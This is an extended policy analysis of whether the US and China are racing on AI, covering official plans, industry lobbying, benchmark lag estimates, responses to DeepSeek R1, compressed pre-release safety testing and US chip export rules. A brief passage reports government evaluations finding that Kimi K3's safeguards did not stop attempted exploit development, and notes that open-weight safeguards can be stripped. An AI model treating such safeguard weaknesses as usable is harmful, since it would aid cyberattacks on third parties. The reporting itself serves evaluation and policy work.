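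Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and opened the order creating it by declaring that America was in a race for technological dominance. The programme is less warlike than that language. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and use them on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. The safeguards concern security, such as vetting users and protecting data from theft. The mission is closer to an effort to spread AI through science than to the AGI programme the commission had asked for. Spreading AI through science is also one of the aims of China's AI Plus.

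The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy states most clearly that speed should come before caution. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race, set up a board to remove bureaucratic obstacles, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He also wanted contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. This is good evidence for the second claim within the armed forces, because the official in charge stated the trade-off himself and gave competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence about the pace of frontier development, because the Pentagon mostly buys models that companies have already built for other customers, and its AI budget is much smaller than theirs. Transformer reports that it requested roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The $13.4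 billion it requested in 2026 was for the broader category of autonomous systems, which includes many drones.

Trump himself connected China with guardrails several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, he dismissed demands for government action to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). At his summit with Xi later that month he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as Reuters recalled in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", in a speech that The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes at length, though he added that AI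 had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. (He called the United States the leader in "superintelligence", but that is his administration's preferred word for AI in general.)

These are direct statements by the person who decides, and they support both the second and the third claim. But Trump had removed Biden's rules long before, without mentioning China, and he dislikes regulation in many industries where China is no threat.

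*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes two Axios journalists who recalled that Biden's senior staff privately calculated every move on AI to keep China from winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that in his farewell address Biden warned of new threats from AI without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead. Yet Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump cancelled the requirement. The two administrations had much the same fear of China but adopted opposite rules, so that fear can't fully explain either policy. It may still have made the rollback easier to defend.

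### Chinese plans

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set three stages: catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025, and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. It also wanted the first AI laws and a system for assessing safety in place by 2025. Both the Chinese and American governments have therefore used the language of rivalry, though China's more recent plans contain less of it.

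In AI Plus (also written AI+), the State Council set targets for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in fields from factories to health care and local government. Transformer interprets the policy's most urgent purpose as boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. Its safety provisions cover opaque or biased algorithms, false answers and data security. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government goes slightly further and promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without committing to a particular path.

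What happens in China can also differ from Beijing's plans. Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, describes Chinese AI policy as an interplay of central government, local governments and markets, and rejects the picture of a single techno-autocracy. A city government that subsidises an AI company may be trying to compete with other Chinese cities more than with the United States.

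**Binding rules.** China has regulated AI more strictly than the US federal government, and it did so while the rivalry was growing. This is strong evidence that rivalry does not make regulation impossible. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to take responsibility for its output, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

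But China's rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information. The 2023 measures exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer could train a very dangerous system without breaking them. The government also softened the draft measures after companies complained. Fear of falling behind could explain that change, but so could a simple desire for growth.

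**The armed forces.** Chinese military writers use "intelligentisation" for the stage of modernisation that follows mechanisation and computer networks. It covers AI for drones, surveillance, logistics and command. At the 2022 party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. China publishes no budget for this. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. By contrast, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2021, from published Chinese military contracts, that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about the same as the Pentagon. That estimate is old and omits secret contracts, but CSET explained how it reached the figure.

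Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, insisted that humans must keep control of all weapon systems that use AI. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI, and he warned of a future like the one in *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. China gives up little by criticising a rival's army in this way, and outsiders cannot check whether its own army follows the principle.

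Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, called for slower AI development everywhere, with China's cooperation, and for continued restrictions on selling China the best chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing answered two days later. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, KPBS reports. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Because the essay combined the two requests, these replies are not clearly a refusal to slow down. Guo objected to the hostility, but he did not say how China would respond to an offer to slow down without the restrictions. Nobody in Washington had made such an offer.

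His answer fits the line the ministry had taken all year. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a spokeswoman said in June that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers. In August the ministry urged everyone to abandon "zero-sum thinking", according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). Xi told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation". He may mean it, but openness is also the policy one would expect from the country that is behind, because it has more to learn from shared technology than the country that is ahead.

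### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones, but people disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first, in order to dominate, or mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy.

There is some evidence that China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025, a few months after the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is much less than its American competitors spend, but enough to suggest that Alibaba is interested in the frontier. The city of Beijing has had a policy to promote AGI since 2023. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons,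 which a government might do if it saw them as strategic assets.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks in English. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can mean a system with many uses, not necessarily one that surpasses people. A city that promotes it may only be promoting chatbots. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it, and he and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body. If officials came to share their view, they would probably fund robots, and AI Plus does emphasise industry.

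On the other side, the best evidence is how consistently the central government describes AI as a tool. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, compared it in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries benefit from electricity by using it widely, and being the first to generate it brings no lasting dominance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The release of open-weight models points in the same direction, since a government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from a model would be foolish to let companies give it away. (It might tolerate this for as long as its companies were behind, because free models win foreign customers.)

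Chinese officials also show some interest in the dangers of AI, though a government worried about them might still race. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects examples, including a Chinese expert's warning of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive, and the founding of a Chinese counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for hopeful signs.

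The public record suggests that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, but it offers much less evidence of what Beijing would want if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an industry that is building around its limits on compute. If Ng is right, the focus on spreading AI through the economy is partly due to a lack of means, and China might behave differently if it had plenty of chips. Planning documents can't show how much of that focus is due to preference and how much to constraint.

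The same test can mislead when applied to Washington, because official plans are a poor guide to frontier AI when companies build the models. Only the advisory commission proposed a government programme to reach AGI. The Genesis Mission is for science, the Action Plan sets no AGI target, and the government has not taken control of companies' computing power. An analyst in Beijing who read only the official documents might conclude that the United States mainly wanted to spread its AI around the world, and would miss that several American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

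### Who talks about a race, and why

The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president "America Must Win the AI War". *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces in detail how technology companies and investors used the race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and looser regulation. Lu drew on the study for the article in *Transformer*.

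The earliest example involving AGI dates from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In its 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify building data centres faster, buying more AI for the government and relaxing copyright limits on training data. A real threat from China might well justify the data centres, but there is reason to be suspicious when OpenAI cites that threat in support of so many separate requests, all of which would benefit OpenAI.

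Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI argued for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that proposed the AGI programme, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

People who worry about AI safety have used the argument too. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned of China's progress in 2021 and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several officials who later worked on Biden's chip controls had connections to CSET or to research on existential risk. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the belief that AGI would bring a decisive advantage took hold in Washington. Amodei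 shares much of that belief, and in May 2026 Anthropic again called for measures to slow China's AI, as Fudan University noted in its analysis of the Washington debate. Slowing China would give the United States more room for safety work, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counts.

Officials who accept the race disagree about chips, just as the companies do. Biden's team restricted sales to China, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wants the world to run on American technology, which means selling more of it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, even called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, while serving an administration that talks constantly about winning. (Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and has close links with Anthropic. The study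 is therefore hard to dismiss as an attack on one camp by the other.)

The study can't establish how much the lobbying achieved. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 after opponents used the China argument against it, but in his veto message he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. The following year the American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom then signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In December 2025 Trump took up the companies' argument when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and wrote that American companies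 had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

The China argument therefore seems to work best on people who already agree with it, and the companies have not relied on it alone. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A legislator who fears that the fund will spend against them may vote against a safety bill even if they have no opinion about China.

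Talk of an AI race can also make it politically risky to support cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

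## Capability gaps, release dates and testing time

If American companies are racing China, the race should show in their behaviour as well as in official plans. Useful evidence includes how far behind the Chinese developers are, who usually overtakes whom, and what American companies did when a Chinese model surprised them.

### Measuring the lead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the American lead, it takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the most recent American record holder which that model matched or beat. A Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. That was the longest lag between 2023 and the end of 2025. The shortest was four months and the average was seven.

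The lag grows daily until a strong Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. In December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, which beat Google's March 2025 record but not the one OpenAI's o3 set in April, so the lag was about eight months.

Epoch AI later compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. The criterion for catching up had changed, so the shorter lag may not mean that open-weight models were catching up rapidly. In the newer comparison, an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap of 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

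The choice of tests matters at least as much. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind on CAISI's own set of benchmarks. V4 Pro almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics tests, where both scored at least 96 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

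CAISI combines such results with a method from educational testing. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

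Public tests can hide a lead, because they stop separating models once all of them score near the top. An annual AI report covered by Scientific American found, using 2024 data, that the American lead in model quality had disappeared. But *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. SPAR (2026) found that developers' own scores averaged 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

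In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and equal in hacking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI has a stake in the result because part of its job is to promote American leadership in AI. But it finalized its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing any results, and a British agency reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

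That agency, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. The range leaves out the worst result for the open-weight models, which is that V4 Pro did worse in the simulated attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

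The gap is wider again in the newest estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
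| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the hardest model to compare with its American rivals because its results vary so much by task. It topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, The Information reported. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It also never took full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20.

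### Open models, Chinese models and copies

People often use the lag of open-weight models to estimate China's lag. This was reasonable by 2026, when nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the best American ones were closed, but it was less reliable earlier. Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, while China's lag over almost the same period was seven months. Differences in method may explain part of the discrepancy, but it also arose because some of the best open-weight models were American. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, for example, credits Meta's Llama-3-405B with reproducing GPT-4's abilities.

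The gap between open and closed models can also diverge again from the gap between US and Chinese models. A strong open-weight release from Meta would narrow the first without bringing China any closer to the US. A strong closed model from Alibaba, which already sells some of its models only through its own servers, would narrow the second without helping open models catch up.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude, using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy its abilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If the accusation is true, part of the measured lag is the time it takes to copy an American model, which is weak evidence of how fast Chinese developers could advance alone.

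It's unclear how much of Chinese models' progress comes from copying American ones. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and counting exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them.

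Copying makes racing partly self-defeating, because each stronger model an American company sells gives its followers something better to copy. As in Gan's model of two countries, an American slowdown would slow the followers too. A company worried about distillation might also keep its best models private, which would protect its lead but leave outsiders knowing less about what it has built.

### Who is the nearest rival?

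GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times by the end of June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Every record holder was American, if one counts London-based Google DeepMind.

This is strong evidence that American companies' main rivals are each other. If the company with the best model holds back its next model for three months of extra testing, it will probably lose first place to another American company, while the best Chinese model will still be catching up with an American model that is four to eight months old.

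The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the pressure because it counts each model separately, even when a company breaks its own record. OpenAI held the record for six and a half months, from September 2024 to the end of March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. That is about as long as the average Chinese lag. Google then led for 16 days before OpenAI took the record back.

An American developer's closest rival is sometimes Chinese. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, behind OpenAI's o1 at about 142 but well ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.1) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (134.9). For a few weeks, DeepSeek was probably OpenAI's nearest competitor. When K3 ranked third in the world, it was ahead of most American developers' models.

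A rival that never leads can still affect policy and investment. NIST says CAISI tests Chinese models because Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that since K3 came out, US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds. Customers may not need the best model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that one near the frontier may be more attractive if it costs 40 percent less.

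But price competition doesn't necessarily speed up frontier development. Axios argues that K3 puts pressure on American companies to lower prices and makes it harder to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If Chinese developers give away a model that is nearly as good a few months later, an expensive American model has less time to earn back its cost. This could lead a company to release models sooner, or its investors to fund less development.

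### DeepSeek's R1 as a test

The release of DeepSeek's R1 is the best available test of how American companies respond to a Chinese surprise. Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. It also surprised investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January 2025. If American companies race against China, their behaviour should differ before and after R1.

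| | Before 20 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | o1 on 17 December; OpenAI announces o3 on 20 December | o3-mini on 31 January; Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February; Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February; o3 on 16 April |
| Price per million output tokens (word fragments) | o1 $60; o1-mini $12; Claude 3.5 Sonnet $15 | R1 itself $2.19; o3-mini $4.40; Claude 3.7 Sonnet $15 |
| Spending plans | Microsoft about $80 billion for its financial year | Meta $60–65 billion, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion for 2025 |

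**Releases.** The strongest evidence of racing is a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to move faster because of a Chinese company. On 27 January he called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to "pull up some releases". He did not say which ones. They almost certainly did not include o3-mini, because three days before R1 appeared he had announced that it would ship in about two weeks, and it did. The full o3 arrived almost four months after OpenAI announced it, so R1 did not cause the company to rush that release either.

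The other American releases of those weeks are weak evidence of a response to Chinese launches. Large models take months to build, so a company can bring forward the launch of a nearly finished model but can't build a new one in response. American developers also release so many models that one of them will usually follow any Chinese launch. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol came out seven days before Kimi K3. If it had come out seven days later, many people would have called it a response.

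The record table shows no speed-up after R1. The next American record came ten weeks later, and o1 held the top spot for longer than any model since GPT-4. Epoch's index has also risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, with no obvious bend after January 2025. This doesn't rule out an effect, because a decision to train a bigger model would take many months to show up, and the four months of data before R1 are a poor baseline.

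OpenAI may have been responding to R1, which was free to use in DeepSeek's app, when it charged much less for o3-mini than it had for o1-mini and let people use o3-mini for free. But prices had been falling quickly before R1, and Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same price as its predecessor. Even if R1 did make access cheaper, that wouldn't show that it sped up development.

Investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought R1 showed that good models needed fewer chips, but the big technology companies still announced higher spending for 2025. Alphabet and Amazon mainly cited customers' demand for cloud computing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned American technology leadership when he announced his budget four days after R1, but he also wanted to improve Meta's products. Companies can't plan spending on this scale in a few days, so Meta had probably planned most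 of it before R1. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had cited competition with China in early January, before R1, when he wrote about his company's plan to spend $80 billion.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to have reacted more strongly to DeepSeek than to its American competitors, which suggests that Altman cares more about how good a competitor is than where it comes from. After Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, he declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's model. News reports claimed that OpenAI had brought the release forward, though an OpenAI executive denied that the code red was why it came out that week.

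One event isn't enough to answer the question, and R1 may have been a weaker threat than later Chinese models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Some people surely did use R1 for such work, but American companies should worry more about a model that takes their paying customers than about one that embarrasses them.

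### Time for testing

Companies can also go faster by testing less before a release. The clearest public evidence concerns OpenAI.

- **GPT-4 (March 2023).** Testers had about six months before the release, according to the *Financial Times*.
- **GPT-4o (May 2024).** Employees told *The Washington Post* that the company squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into a week to meet a launch date. *The Wall Street Journal* gave safety staff nine days and reported the motive: executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. GPT-4o came out the day before it. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners.
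- **o3 (April 2025).** The *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals. OpenAI credited greater efficiency, including automated tests.

In both of the rushed cases, the rivals named in the reporting were American. The o3 report is especially informative because it appeared less than three months after R1, when China would have been an obvious explanation. However, the accounts come from unnamed employees, who may not have known all of the executives' concerns. Shorter testing also isn't necessarily worse, since a week of automated tests might find more than a month of manual ones. The evidence comes from a single company, so it can't show how common rushed testing is. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training over safety concerns in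 2026, so the trend has not all been in one direction.

Outsiders get little time to test Chinese models before a release becomes permanent. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on 23 July. They had run only a selection of their hacking tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

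Neither agency explains why Moonshot allowed so little time. The company may have wanted to attract attention before the next American release, or to reach Chinese customers before DeepSeek and Alibaba did. It may also have seen little point in waiting, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

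## How US chip export rules work

The US government has aimed its chip export rules at China from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. For most sales of advanced chips to China, it applies a presumption of denial, meaning that it will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives it a good reason to approve the sale.

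BIS can also control chips that never enter the United States. If a foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or machines, its products can need an American licence. This covers the chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia.

### Measuring a chip

Most of the rules rely on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length).

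A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This counts as two operations, so the formula doubles the number of steps per second. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so the TPP is the same. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's.

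TPP does not measure how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips or with its own memory. Links between chips are important for training large models, which uses thousands of chips at once, while memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that performed well except on the measures BIS used at the time.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | TPP per square millimetre | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
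|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. BIS restricted sales to civilian buyers as well, because China deliberately merges civilian and military research and an exporter can't easily tell where a chip will end up. BIS was concerned with how the Chinese state could use AI rather than with how safely Chinese companies were building it.

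A chip needed a licence if it both reached 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second, a speed limit recorded in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the links. It legally sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, in China. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

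In October 2023, BIS removed the link-speed condition, explaining that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, as Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS replaced the condition with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), this was to stop companies from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip. The strictest controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

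A lower band covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, fell just outside both parts of this band.

The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China and extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Companies had complained that the first rule gave them no time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. BIS also invited proposals for chips that could work together in groups of up to 256 but exchange almost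 no data with anything outside the group. Such chips would be useful for small jobs but nearly useless for training a frontier model, so BIS could have exempted them and targeted dangerous training more precisely than a limit on each chip's power does.

In December 2024, BIS restricted the foreign memory and machines that Chinese companies needed to build their own AI chips. The rules covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI processor, if it moved more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS also claimed control over many foreign chipmaking machines bound for China if they contained even one American-made chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* estimates that this covered virtually every such machine in the world. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the purpose was to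 delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry, a much broader aim than keeping chips from China's military. But the memory limit applied only to memory sold separately, so the H20, which has faster memory than an H100, remained legal.

### Rationing chips worldwide

Under the older rules, companies in most countries could buy large numbers of American chips, which Chinese customers might use. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips to any country. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies had almost free access, and China and other countries under arms embargoes had none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel and Poland, each had a cap of about 790 million TPP (roughly 50,000 H100s) up to 2027. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025)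 compares this grouping to Allied rationing in the First World War.

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control AI models themselves. It required a licence to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted open-weight models.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, because they would burden American companies and offend friendly governments. This left it unclear whether the 2023 restriction on Chinese companies abroad still applied, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody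 knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and data centres could keep using them.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. This time the government looked at memory and link speed, where the H20 was strong. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

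Three months later the government promised to grant the licences after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Lawyers doubted this was legal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

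In December Trump went further and promised to allow sales of the H200, which has a TPP 6.7 times the H20's, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now decides case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sales to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States or delay any American order. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment.

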